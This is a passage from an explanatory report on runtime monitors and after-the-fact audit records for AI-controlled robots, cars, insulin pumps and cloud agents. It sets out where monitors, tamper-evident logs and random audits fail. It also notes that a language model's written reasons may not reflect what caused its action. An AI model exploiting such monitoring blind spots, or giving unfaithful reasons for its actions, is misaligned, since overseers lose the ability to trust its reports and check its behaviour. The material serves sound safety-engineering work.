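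A model can also fit so badly that the monitor becomes useless. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, proved a safety rule for a neural network that drives a car on a simulated highway. The simulator did not match its own written specification. In its default configuration, the "brake" action lowered a target speed by one step, so a car with a speed of 10 and a target of 20 would accelerate to 15 when told to brake. Prebet and colleagues trained a new network that could brake directly, but the simulated traffic still diverged from the model. A full model check would have switched their safety filter off in most situations. They kept only the part that tests whether the current state lies in the region the proof covers, so they no longer tested whether the traffic moves as the proof assumes.

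### Rules about time, and how nearly a system breaks them

ModelPlex needs equations of motion. Many requirements only say what must happen and by when, and engineers can write these in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for quantities that change over time. Its main operators are "always" and "eventually", each with a time window. A driving rule might be:

always, for the next 5 seconds: gap to the vehicle ahead ≥ 20 m

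A glucose rule can combine both operators:

always, for the next 6 hours: if glucose < 70 mg/dL, then eventually, within 30 minutes: glucose ≥ 70 mg/dL

Such a formula gives a yes or no and also a *robustness score*, which measures by how much a run satisfies or breaks the rule. "Always" takes the smallest margin in its time window, and "eventually" takes the largest. If the gap to the vehicle ahead goes from 34 metres to 27, 22 and 26, the score of the driving rule is +2 metres. If the smallest gap were 17 metres, the score would be −3 metres.

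For the glucose rule, the software finds the highest reading in each half-hour, subtracts 70, and keeps the lowest result. If the worst half-hour of the night peaks at 76 mg/dL, the score is +6. If it peaks at 67, the score is −3 and the patient's glucose has stayed low for too long. The score reflects only what the rule mentions, so a fall to 45 mg/dL gets the same score as a fall to 68 if the patient recovers at the same time, although the first is far more dangerous.

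The time windows also determine whether a monitor can ever reach a verdict. A finite run can violate an open-ended "always" rule, such as the one about keeping a metre from pedestrians, but can never confirm it. Without its time limits, the glucose rule would become "whenever glucose is low, it eventually recovers". No finite record can show that this rule is either satisfied or violated, because a patient who is low now may recover later, and one who has recovered may go low again.

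*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only formulas in which every time window ends. The lengths of the nested windows add up to the length of record that is always enough for a verdict, which is six and a half hours for the glucose rule. A monitor may find a violation sooner, but it may need the full six and a half hours to confirm that the night was acceptable, and a pump that has to choose a dose now cannot wait that long.

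### Predicting the score

A *predictive monitor* forecasts the rest of the run, usually with a learned model, and calculates the forecast's robustness score. The forecast may be wrong, so the monitor needs a margin for error. *Conformal prediction* calculates this margin from the model's past errors and works with any kind of model.

Suppose engineers have 99 calibration runs that were not used to train the predictor, and they will accept an error rate of 5 percent. For each run, they calculate how much the predictor overestimated the score. They sort the errors and take the 95th smallest as the bound.

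If the next run comes from the same conditions, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 runs. It therefore has a 95 percent chance of landing in the lowest 95 places and staying within the bound. In general, with *n* runs and an error rate *δ*, the bound is the error at place (*n* + 1)(1 − *δ*), rounded up. An error rate of 5 percent requires at least 19 runs.

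If the bound on prediction error is 4 metres and the predictor predicts that the car will satisfy the driving rule with 6 metres to spare, the guaranteed margin is 2 metres. If the predicted margin is only 3 metres, which is less than the bound, the monitor raises an alarm.

The 95 percent figure is an average over all cases, so the rate can be much lower under particular conditions. For example, if nine drives in ten are on dry roads, and the bound holds on 99 percent of dry drives but only 59 percent of rainy ones, the overall rate is still 95 percent. The figure also applies to one prediction per run. A monitor that makes a new prediction every tenth of a second has many more chances to be wrong during a trip.

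An average failure rate can hide frequent failures in rare conditions, even when the test is large. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026), a paper on how regulators might evaluate AI systems, simulates a system that fails 15 percent of the time on a group that makes up 1 percent of tasks. Its overall failure rate is only about 2 percent, and it passed an audit of 1,600 tasks essentially every time. A guarantee for the rare group would need 312 cases from that group, which would take an audit of 31,200 tasks if they were sampled at random.

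### When conditions change

The counting argument fails under distribution shift because the next run happens under different conditions from the other 99. Two groups proposed different ways to correct it in 2025.

Zhao and colleagues assume a limit on the shift in conditions. One measure of the shift is *total variation*, the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If this is at most 3 percentage points, a bound that holds in 98 percent of runs under the old conditions holds in at least 95 percent under the new ones, so the engineers take the 98th smallest of their 99 errors instead of the 95th. If the limit were 5 points, they would need a bound that never fails under the old conditions, which no finite set of runs can guarantee.

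Zhao and colleagues, who tested their method on simulated drone swarms, acknowledge that engineers often do not know the exact limit on the shift and may have to choose a figure, as they do for disturbances in other control systems. If the real shift is larger than the chosen figure, the guarantee fails without any sign.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, regard any such limit as possibly unrealistic and let the bound adapt during operation. After each prediction, the monitor looks at whether the true score fell inside the predicted range, then updates its working error rate:

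*δ*ₜ₊₁ = *δ*ₜ + *γ*(*δ* − *e*ₜ)

Here *δ* is the target error rate, *e*ₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and *γ* sets the speed of adjustment. With a target of 5 percent and *γ* of 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which widens later ranges, and a success raises it by 0.0005. These changes balance at 19 successes per miss, which is a 5 percent miss rate.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the new conditions, but it covers only the long run. If the working rate starts at the target, the share of misses after *T* predictions differs from 5 percent by at most (0.95 + *γ*)/(*γT*). After 1,000 predictions this limit is 9.6 percentage points, so nearly 15 percent of them could have been misses. After 10,000 it is about 1 point. An insulin system predicting every five minutes would take about five weeks to make 10,000 predictions.

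The misses could also all come in the first minutes after the weather turns or a patient falls ill. The formula counts a miss of ten centimetres the same as a miss of ten metres. The monitor also needs the outcome of each prediction, but if an alarm stops the car, nobody finds out whether the predicted collision would have happened.

Wider ranges cause more false alarms. Lin and colleagues counter this with incremental learning, in which the monitor keeps several predictors and selects among them as conditions change. They tested the combination by predicting collisions for a small-scale car among fixed obstacles and a race car among moving ones. The adaptive method maintained its guaranteed coverage where other methods did not.

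For a single dangerous manoeuvre, the approach of Zhao and colleagues is more useful than the adaptive approach, provided that someone can justify the assumed limit. The adaptive approach only controls the long-run average of misses, which is inadequate when the first miss can kill. It suits systems that make many predictions, receive the outcomes quickly and can tolerate some early mistakes.

An AI controller can itself cause the shift. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) studies power grids, where the controller chooses how the grid operates, so current conditions generally differ from anything in the historical data. The paper's method calibrates on a fresh sample from current operation. Reusing the old data would mean giving more weight to cases that resemble the new conditions, and engineers do not know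 how much more likely each case has become.

Detecting a shift from the failures it causes takes time, as another simulation in *Conformance as a Distribution* shows. When a system's failure rate jumped from 2 to 20 percent, a statistical monitor raised an alarm in every trial, after 55 tasks on average. When the rate only quadrupled, to 8 percent, the monitor raised an alarm in just 45 percent of trials, after an average of 490 tasks. That delay may be tolerable for a machine that sorts parcels, but 490 is a large number of insulin doses or lane changes to carry out before an alarm.

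### Unfamiliar does not mean unsafe

A quicker approach is to check the inputs instead of waiting for failures. An *out-of-distribution detector* scores how much an input differs from the training data, and the system can slow down, stop or ask for help when the score is high. Lin and colleagues argue that this measures the wrong thing. They trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of the new settings, the motion looked very different from the training data, but the pole stayed up. The network performed well with a different mass but tended to do worse as gravity increased. A detector that raised an alarm at every unfamiliar input would have stopped the cart unnecessarily many times.

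An alternative is to monitor the safety rule itself, which here requires the pole to stay within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The rule's robustness score is the smaller of the two margins, so one degree of tilt counts the same as one unit of distance, although the limits are 12 degrees and only 2.4 units. A designer would normally rescale the margins before comparing them.

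Warning signs may also appear inside the model. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) tests whether a robot model's internal activity can be used to rank runs by their risk of failure when the camera image changes. The paper acknowledges that such a ranking is far from sufficient for a working monitor. A deployed version would need a threshold calibrated on separate data, and tests of its false alarms, missed failures and warning time.

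If a safety argument relies on a learned barrier function, a monitor can test that function directly. Proving the function correct for every possible state quickly requires too much computation, so *Formal verification of neural certificates done dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) proposes checking the conditions the function must satisfy while the system runs, without access to the controller.

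*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks the learned function meant to guarantee a robot arm's safety, accumulating statistical evidence against it as the arm moves. "Anytime-valid" means that the limit on false alarms holds however long the monitor runs. When the evidence is strong enough, the robot stops and its joint brakes lock. In 180 runs with faults, the arm left its safe set 83 times without this stop and 19 times with it. The remaining 19 failures show that a correct alarm can still come too late. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults.

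### Alarms that leave time to act

How early an alarm must come depends on what the system will do in response. *RESCUE* (2026) examines 66 failed runs of a robot model on a set of manipulation tasks, returning to saved moments in each run to test whether the robot could still recover. When the robot carried on without any change, only 14 of the 66 runs contained a moment that met the paper's criterion for recovery. In those 14, the last such moment came at a median of step 44 out of 220. In runs where the robot later dropped an object, it had typically lost the chance to recover 34 steps before the drop.

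A scripted recovery manoeuvre raised the number of recoverable runs to 33 and moved the median deadline to step 64. An alarm at step 50 could therefore be early enough for this manoeuvre but too late for the other fallback. The monitors in the study often raised their alarms after the deadline, and a tally of correctly predicted failures would count those alarms the same as timely ones. In 32 runs, neither response would have worked at any of the saved moments.

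One remedy is to give each safety certificate an expiry time. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) describes a controller that has to obtain a new certificate before the current one expires. The software uses current measurements to estimate how long the certificate will remain sound, and compares that with the longest time a replacement could take plus one sampling interval.

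If a replacement takes up to 0.25 seconds and the software samples every 0.05 seconds, the software needs 0.3 seconds remaining. Once the certificate's deadline has passed and 0.3 seconds or less remain, the software stops waiting and starts the fallback. A slow computer therefore triggers a stop instead of creating a hidden danger, provided that 0.25 seconds is the true worst case.

### A correct rule and an old map

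All these methods rely on measurements of the world that may be out of date. The warehouse robot needs 0.95 metres of clearance at 1.2 m/s, as calculated earlier, so the check must reject that speed when the reliable clearance is 0.8 metres.

Now suppose someone has left a pallet 0.8 metres ahead since the map was made, so the map still shows 2 metres of free space. The check calculates a margin of +1.05 metres when the true margin is −0.15 metres, and it allows the command. The robot will not brake until it has travelled another 1.05 metres, when the map shows 0.95 metres remaining, so it hits the pallet at full speed.

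Most of the monitors described above would not raise an alarm. The robot moves as its model predicts, so comparing successive positions reveals no error. A conformal bound calibrated with fresh maps does not account for errors of this kind, and Lin and colleagues explicitly assume that their monitor has an error-free map. An aisle with a pallet in it may look familiar, so a detector for unfamiliar inputs may miss it. According to Or, a filter for harmful instructions would not help, since "move to the target pallet" is a harmless request.

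The missing check is on the evidence, not the action. Or's proposal replaces the single estimate with a set of states that the evidence cannot rule out, and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. For the robot, this means reducing the mapped clearance by its largest possible error.

That figure depends partly on the map's age. If carts in the aisle can approach at 1.2 m/s, a one-second-old map showing 2 metres of clearance guarantees only 0.8 metres, so the check rejects the command. With these numbers, the robot may proceed only if its map is less than about 0.9 seconds old, even if the cart stops at the moment of the check.

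An allowance for moving carts does not account for a pallet that a forklift has just lowered into the gap. To avoid the pallet, the robot needs a current reading from a sensor that covers the floor ahead, and an instruction to stop when the reading does not match the map.

### Hazards that no rule describes

Better evidence does not help a system detect a violation if nobody has written the relevant rule. Lin and colleagues assume that a safety rule exists and does not change, and most of the methods above need something similar. A car can keep the required distance from every other vehicle while driving into a street that the police have closed. The glucose rule allows 25 minutes at 45 mg/dL, and an engineer can add a lower limit only after someone notices the problem.

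For some hazards, even an attentive engineer would not know which assumptions to write down. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, considers flight software that learns to control a damaged aircraft. If engineers could state which kinds of damage the software must handle, certifying it would be conceptually a standard problem. Rushby finds it almost impossible to state them usefully, because any part of any flight surface can break off cleanly or stay partly attached and flap. Outside the stated assumptions, simulations provide the only assurance, which Rushby calls weak.

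Detectors of unfamiliar inputs are the only tool here that needs no list of hazards, which is a good reason to keep them despite their false alarms. They would probably flag an aircraft with half a tail, but they are less likely to flag a hazard made of ordinary parts, such as a familiar street on a day when it is unsafe. When a missing rule leads to harm, the monitor's log may show that every check passed, and investigators will have to find the hazard in the rest of the record.

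## What a record can establish after the event

To explain why the warehouse robot hit a pallet that its map did not show, an auditor needs a record of which checks passed, what the robot's sensors picked up, what its map contained and how old the map was. The table lists the contents of a useful record.

| Item in the record | Question it helps an auditor answer |
|---|---|
| Inputs, such as sensor readings and user entries | Did evidence of the hazard reach the software? |
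| State estimate | Did the software interpret that evidence correctly? |
| Proposed action | Did the AI system choose the harmful action, or did a later component introduce it? |
| Rules in force, with their thresholds | Did the action break a rule, or did no rule cover the hazard? |
| The check's decision and reason | Did the check run, and which limit did it apply? |
| Action executed | Did the brakes, motors or pump carry out the command? |
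| Versions of the software, model and settings | Which system should the auditor replay, and which other machines may have the same fault? |
| Synchronised time | What happened first, and how long did each step take? |

Many findings come from comparing two of these items. If the robot's lidar readings include the pallet but its state estimate does not, the perception software was at fault. If neither includes it, the robot may have needed another sensor. When the glucose of a patient on an insulin pump rises overnight, the algorithm may have commanded too little insulin or the pump may have delivered less than commanded, and a record of commands alone cannot show which happened.

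Clock errors can reverse the apparent order of events. Suppose a car detects a pedestrian and brakes 0.2 seconds later, but its camera's clock runs 0.3 seconds ahead of its brakes' clock. The log will show the car braking 0.1 seconds before it detected the pedestrian. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026), a design for auditing AI agents that act through software tools, avoids this by relying on a single recorder's clock and numbering the entries in order.

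### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder to continuously store sensor data and internal status. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into a draft standard for robots that interact with people. They call the box "ethical" because they consider it irresponsible to deploy such a robot without a recorder.

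Under the draft, data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot disturb the robot. Each entry has the time on both the recorder's clock and the robot's, in case they differ. Other fields hold each motor's commanded and actual positions, camera frames, sound clips, and a decision code with a reason. When the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so someone has to secure the data soon after an accident.

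The draft's main weakness is that every field about what the robot sensed, decided or did is optional. Going by the list of fields alone, a recorder could comply while storing little more than times and checksums.

*A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of a recorder in a staged accident. Volunteers played out a scenario in which a warehouse worker wearing a powered exoskeleton on his arms scuffles with his supervisor, who falls and hurts his back. Later, while working alone, the worker drops a box on his face. Two investigators who had not seen the events then interviewed the cast and examined the recorder's data.

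After the second accident, the worker said the exoskeleton had stopped responding, while his manager thought he had been too upset to control it. The data supported the worker, because every reading fell to zero at the time of the accident. The organisers had in fact planned a power cut. The paper calls the zeros unambiguous evidence of the power cut. That seems slightly too strong, since the recorder had no field for supply voltage and a failed sensor connection can also produce zeros.

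The investigators could not establish whether the worker had pushed his supervisor. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, but because of a fault that day, it had captured nothing from the muscle sensors that control the exoskeleton. It also sampled only once a second, and a shove can take less time than that. Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues write in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits* that investigations need witnesses and forensic evidence as well as recorder data, and people to interpret all of it.

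### How a hash chain exposes edits

The draft standard protects each entry with a checksum, a short number calculated from the entry's contents. This catches accidental damage, but someone who edits an entry on purpose can calculate a new checksum to match.

A *hash chain* makes edits harder to hide. It uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any piece of data into a fixed-length fingerprint. Changing one character produces a different fingerprint, and with a sound function it is impractical to find two entries that share one. Each fingerprint in the chain covers the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

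*h*ₜ = H(*e*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁)

where *e*ₜ is entry number *t* and H is the hash function. Suppose entry 500 shows that the robot's map was 40 seconds old, and someone changes this to 0.4 seconds. The entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If the editor recalculates that fingerprint, entry 501 no longer matches, because its own fingerprint was calculated from the old one. The editor has to redo every fingerprint from entry 500 to the end of the log.

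A company that keeps a hash-chained log can alter an entry and quickly recompute every later fingerprint, so the chain gives little protection against that company, which may also be the one facing a claim for damages. The company could also delete the last few entries without breaking any link. Depositing the latest fingerprint with an outside party at regular intervals reveals changes to anything logged before the deposit, because the altered log would no longer match the outside copy. Entries made since the last deposit remain exposed. If a robot deposits a fingerprint every minute and crashes 40 seconds after the last one, its owner could still rewrite those 40 seconds.

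*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), an audit system for teams of robots, seals each batch of messages by combining them into a single fingerprint, which it gives to the machine's vendor, the algorithm's supplier, the factory operator, the insurer and the regulator. Each message also has a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. In simulated tests without signatures or seals, forged messages led the analysis to blame an innocent party in all 450 attempts. With both, the forgeries did not change the verdict. An attacker could still delete sealed messages, but this left a visible gap, and the analysis then gave a range for each party's responsibility instead of one figure.

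Rhodes and Kang ran 10,000 trials of each of two attacks. In one they altered, reordered or deleted log entries, and in the other they made changes that bypassed the authorisation step. Their validator rejected every tampered log and no genuine one. They acknowledge that this confirms the mechanism works as designed, but doesn't show how it would perform against an attacker who can forge a signature.

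A hash chain preserves false entries as well as true ones. The robot's log would still show two metres of free space in front of the pallet, because the map showed that and nobody edited the log. Signatures have the same limit. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that an AI system which prescribes drugs should first collect signed statements from separate services about the patient's record, possible drug interactions and the prescriber's licence. The signatures prove which service made each statement, but a service with bad data will sign a false statement.

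Fingerprints also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. Rhodes and Kang assume that the operator runs the system so that every event is recorded. To support this assumption, they let only one component change anything, and that component must get a receipt from the recorder before it acts. The recording step took 0.8 milliseconds in their prototype, which most machines could tolerate. But an emergency brake should not have to wait for a recorder that has crashed, so a car would need an exception for such cases, which are the ones that matter most to an investigator.

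### Replaying the same decision

*Exact replay* runs the same software and should give the same decision. If it does, the auditor can then find out which component went wrong. If the decision differs, the record is missing something that influenced the original decision, or the auditor has the wrong version of the software.

Running "the same software" again may not give exactly the same result, because a neural network adds up long lists of rounded numbers, and the total can change slightly with the order of addition. Du and Chen explain that a server handling several requests at once may change this order, so they run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, with the model's weights and random seeds fixed. If the model runs on an outside company's service, they can only repeat the replay many times and report how often, and how closely, it matches.

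He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, test a narrower kind of replay, in which a script reconstructs executed actions from a hash-linked log. In their prototype, an AI model proposes changes to a company's cloud computers, such as shutting down a server, and a separate control layer checks each proposal against written policies and the current state of the system. In a test with 10,000 proposals for simulated cloud operations, the control layer blocked all 2,500 unsafe proposals and executed the 7,500 routine ones. The script then correctly reconstructed all 7,500 executed actions.

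This replay began with the recorded proposal. It repeated the check and the translation of the proposal into a command, both of which the design assumes are deterministic. It did not rerun the AI model, which could propose something else in an identical situation. The testbed was also all software, with no sensors or moving parts. The result is good evidence that a log can preserve enough to reproduce the decisions of a rule-based check, but it does not show that an auditor could reproduce how a robot perceived a cluttered aisle.

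The test also depended on information outside the chain. In He and Yu's definition, each entry contains only a fingerprint of the data the check used. Nobody can recover the data from the fingerprint, so the operator must also store the data.

Recording every decision in detail takes a lot of storage for a fleet of robots. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) describes a system called TRACE that records each decision along with the evidence, the alternatives and a reason. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would produce 1.7 to 4.2 gigabytes a day, and 100,000 robots would produce more than 30 petabytes in six months. At 2 to 5 kilobytes per decision, the records are too small to include full camera images, so an auditor could replay the robot's planning but not its perception.

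To save space, Temel suggests keeping full detail for 24 hours and then reducing routine decisions to summaries, unless something has flagged them. This works for crashes and alarms. But a missed hazard isn't flagged, so if someone discovers it a week later, only the summary will be left.

### Asking what would have happened otherwise

*Counterfactual replay* means changing something in the recorded event and calculating what would have followed. For example, suppose a car travelling at 15 m/s starts braking 15 metres before it reaches a pedestrian. Slowing at 6 m/s², it needs 18.75 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 6.7 m/s. If it had started braking half a second earlier, it would have had 22.5 metres and stopped nearly 4 metres short.

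The record supports the part of this calculation that concerns the car, because it includes the braking the car achieved on that road. It contains other people's reactions only to what the car did, so a simulator has to supply how they would have reacted if the car had acted differently. For example, a pedestrian who sees a car slowing down may step out sooner, and a driver close behind may fail to stop.

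If a patient's glucose fell to 52 mg/dL overnight after an insulin dose, an auditor may ask whether half a unit less would have kept it above 70. The answer is yes if one unit lowers this patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL, since the lowest reading would have been 72, but no if one unit lowers it by 30, since the lowest reading would have been 67. One night's data may not settle which figure is right, because food and exercise also affect glucose. An honest audit would report both answers and the assumption behind each.

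Counterfactual replay can also mislead when an accident has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose two controllers each send a command that would make a robot arm strike a worker. If either command is removed, the arm still strikes the worker, so a test that removes them one at a time finds no cause. Du and Chen calculate responsibility by finding the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the harm and dividing one by the size of that set (counting any other events that the analysis has to hold fixed). Here both commands must be removed, so each controller's responsibility is one half. Their method also counts omissions, such as a supervisor's failure to order a stop.

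A test of the method in a simulated factory used patterns drawn from 42 public reports of robot accidents. In 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault, the method assigned no blame. Language models given the same records assigned blame every time, although their instructions allowed the answer "none".

The method succeeded partly because the simulated factory runs identically every time, so it could test each suspected cause by rerunning the accident. On a separate set of 184 logs from failed AI tasks that could not be rerun, a reduced version of the method picked the right agent 41 percent of the time, compared with 41 to 51 percent for language models. A real accident falls between these cases because an auditor can rerun the software but not the physical events on the road or in the patient.

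A record that omits the rules in force at the time may let an auditor work out what caused an accident but not who was to blame. When Du and Chen kept the causes the same and changed only the rules each party had to follow, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 percent of cases.

### How much a clean sample shows

Most decisions end in no accident, and there are far too many for people to review. Auditors can examine a random sample instead. If a fraction *p* of all decisions are faulty, the chance of finding no fault in *n* randomly chosen decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest fault rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample:

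(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers find no faults in 300 randomly chosen decisions, they can be 95 percent confident that the fault rate is below about 1 percent. This means that if the true rate were 1 percent or higher, a sample of that size would contain no faults no more than about one time in twenty. If the reviewers find one fault, the upper bound rises to about 1.6 percent.

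Whether 1 percent is good enough depends on how many decisions the machine makes. An insulin algorithm that adjusts the dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so a 1 percent fault rate would mean nearly three faulty adjustments a day. Reviewers would need about 315,000 decisions without a fault to bound the rate at one fault a year.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that reviewers recognise every fault. If they spot only half of the faults, the bound for 300 clean decisions doubles to about 2 percent. Decisions flagged by a runtime check are not a random sample, and reviewing only those will reveal false alarms but not the hazards the check missed. Three hundred consecutive moments from one drive are much weaker evidence than 300 moments from different drives.

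The research organisation RAND applied the same rule to road deaths. The United States has about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing three by this rate gives 275 million miles, the figure reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on Engineering.com. A self-driving fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years.

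According to Driverless Future, a website about self-driving cars, RAND should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. Counting crashes changes the figure only slightly, to 291 million miles. If 50 percent confidence is enough, the requirement falls to 67 million miles.

Distances like these are now achievable. Waymo's cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a driver by 2026, though with many versions of the software. Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes many more miles than showing that it is no worse. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) lists RAND's estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20 percent improvement and Mobileye's estimate of 30 billion to show a far larger improvement. It criticises these estimates for using a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate when crashes are few, and offers a method for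 fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes.

A more basic objection is that the calculation counts only the miles driven as evidence. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues that nobody would build a self-driving car without strong reasons to expect it to be safe, so engineers should ask how much the driving adds to that confidence. Suppose they are 90 percent sure that a car's death rate is a tenth of the human rate, and believe that otherwise it equals the human rate. After 100 million miles without a death, they should be 96 percent sure of the lower rate. This reasoning is more realistic, but most of the final confidence comes from the initial 90 percent, which has to rest on proofs and tests that an auditor can examine.

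### Whether the recorded reason was the real one

A recorder can store the reason for a decision only if the system produces one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) suggests that a record of a robot's internal ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover exactly why the robot made a wrong decision. This is plausible for a robot that works through explicit rules, because the recorded steps are the ones that produced the action.

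A neural network has no such list of steps. When a language model controls a robot and writes out its reasons, the text is another output of the network and may not give the actual cause of the action. The robot may report that it stopped because a person was near when it was reacting to glare on the floor. In a report on AI safety research and the management of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) recommend that developers log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Such logs may give investigators useful leads, but they are not direct evidence of what caused an action.

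Other ways of extracting reasons have similar problems. Some networks compute "attention weights", which indicate how much each part of the input contributed to a step of the calculation. Temel cites research showing that these weights often don't show what caused the output.

Temel counts a decision as one an auditor can reconstruct if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a reason, even if the reason is wrong. TRACE scored 98.1 percent on this measure over 500 simulated decisions, but the simulation determined how often reasons went missing, for instance by cutting 2 percent of them short.

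He and Yu's control layer checks whether an AI model's stated reason is true by comparing it with measurements from the system. If the model proposes shutting down a server because its processor is overloaded, but the processor is running at 15 percent, the layer rejects the request. This check caught 175 unsafe proposals that had passed the written policies. However, it cannot catch a reason that is true but irrelevant. For example, if a robot reacts to glare and the stated reason is that a person was nearby, the reason will pass as long as a person was there.

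Replay is a better test, because an auditor can change the input cited as the reason and see whether the decision changes. In one of Temel's examples, a robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away and records that it would have slowed down instead of stopping if the distance had been at least 2 metres. An auditor can change the distance to 2.1 metres and rerun the software. This needs no assumptions about how the worker would have reacted, since the test covers a single decision. If the robot still stops, the recorded reason was wrong or incomplete. If it slows down, the distance mattered, but the glare may have mattered as well, and the auditor would have to think of removing it to find out.

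## How checks before action and audits after it work together

An audit makes later actions safer only if someone uses its findings to change the machine or its checks. Engineers do this in a loop. They log every proposed action and the runtime check's verdict on it, select cases for review, and judge whether each verdict was right. They use those judgements to estimate how often the check raises false alarms and how often it misses hazards. They then revise the rule or the model behind it, replay old cases against the revision, deploy it, and watch whether the failure comes back.

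### From a log to an error rate

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) sets out the first steps for a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. The log records each verdict separately, along with the driving conditions, such as a city street on a dry day at 10 to 15 m/s. An error rate measured in those conditions may not apply to a wet road at night. The log has to include the planned movements that the monitor allowed, because any hazards it missed are among them.

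Reviewers judge each verdict by a rule they fixed beforehand. For example, an intervention was right only if continuing would have broken a stated safety condition. The rule can't use the monitor's own risk score, because the judgment would then be circular. Or proposes reporting the share of unsafe proposals that the check stopped and the share of safe ones that it interrupted. A separate figure covers unsafe proposals stopped in time, since a verdict can arrive too late to stop the action.

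Reviewers should also record whether each error was a false alarm or a missed hazard. Salako and Muhammad consider a hypothetical monitor that makes its first error after about 900 billion correct decisions. If a cautious assessor knows which kind of error occurred, the monitor needs about 10 trillion more correct decisions before the assessor is again 95 percent confident in it. If the log shows only that some error occurred, a similar analysis gives about a thousandth as many. Knowing the kind of error lowers confidence more because a good monitor should almost never make that particular error, so even one is strong evidence that the monitor is not good. These are worst-case figures for an extreme reliability target, but they show that a vague log can make it seem much easier to restore trust in a system than it is.

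### A million proposed actions

Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots proposes a million actions, of which 100 are unsafe. A check that catches 99 percent of unsafe actions lets one through.

That result assumes that the check can recognise every kind of unsafe action equally well. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 come from a perception error that the check shares, such as the outdated warehouse map, on which both the planner and the check rely. The check catches none of these 20 and 99 percent of the other 80, so the number that get through is

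20 + 0.01 × 80 = 20.8

or about 21. The true catch rate is 79 percent.

Making the check ten times better at the ordinary hazards would only reduce the total to 20.1, while an independent sensor that exposed half of the shared errors would reduce it to 10.8. It has been argued that a check should not depend entirely on the model it evaluates, and the arithmetic suggests that it should not depend entirely on the same evidence either. Separate software reading the same bad map would not reduce the total.

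Random audits are unlikely to reveal the problem. A 1 percent sample would contain none of the 21 missed hazards about four times out of five. If reviewers found no missed hazards in those 10,000 decisions, the sampling rule in the previous section would let them conclude only that there were probably fewer than 300 in the million, which is three times the number of unsafe proposals. To have a 95 percent chance of including at least one missed hazard, they would have to examine about 13 percent of all decisions.

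Reviewing every intervention would not help either, because the 21 missed hazards would not be among them. If the check also stops one safe action in a thousand, it will intervene about 1,080 times, and about 1,000 of those will be false alarms. At five minutes each, reviewers would spend 90 hours, mostly on false alarms. A single robot that makes ten proposals a second produces a million in 28 hours.

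Reviewers therefore need other reasons to open a case. These include bad outcomes, such as a collision or a severe low in a patient's glucose, near misses, such as hard braking, and reports from outsiders, such as a warehouse worker, a patient or a school district. A trigger is useful here only if the shared error does not affect it. A near-miss detector that measured distances on the old map would miss the pallet just as the check did, but a bump sensor or a worker's complaint would still reveal it. The random sample is still worth keeping because it may turn up a hazard that nobody thought to set a trigger for.

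### Judging an action that never happened

When a check blocks an action, the log shows what happened after the block. If a car brakes and does not crash, the braking may have prevented a crash or may have been unnecessary.

Telling a correct intervention from a false alarm can require fine judgement, as an invented log in Salako and Muhammad's paper shows. The monitor intervenes when an object is 23.1 metres away and the gap is closing at 7.5 m/s, and again at 22.4 metres and 7.3 m/s. Contact is about 3.1 seconds away in both cases, but the log classes the first intervention as correct and the second as a false alarm. These measurements can't explain the difference, so the labels depend on a reconstruction of what the car would have done without the intervention.

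Engineers can simulate what would have happened if a person had not intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel et al., 2020) describes how Waymo did this for 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators on board. After an operator took over, engineers simulated the next few seconds as if the car had kept control, using its recorded sensor data and the software version it had been running. If the simulated car overlapped with the recorded position of another road user, they replaced that person's recorded movement with a model of how someone would have reacted.

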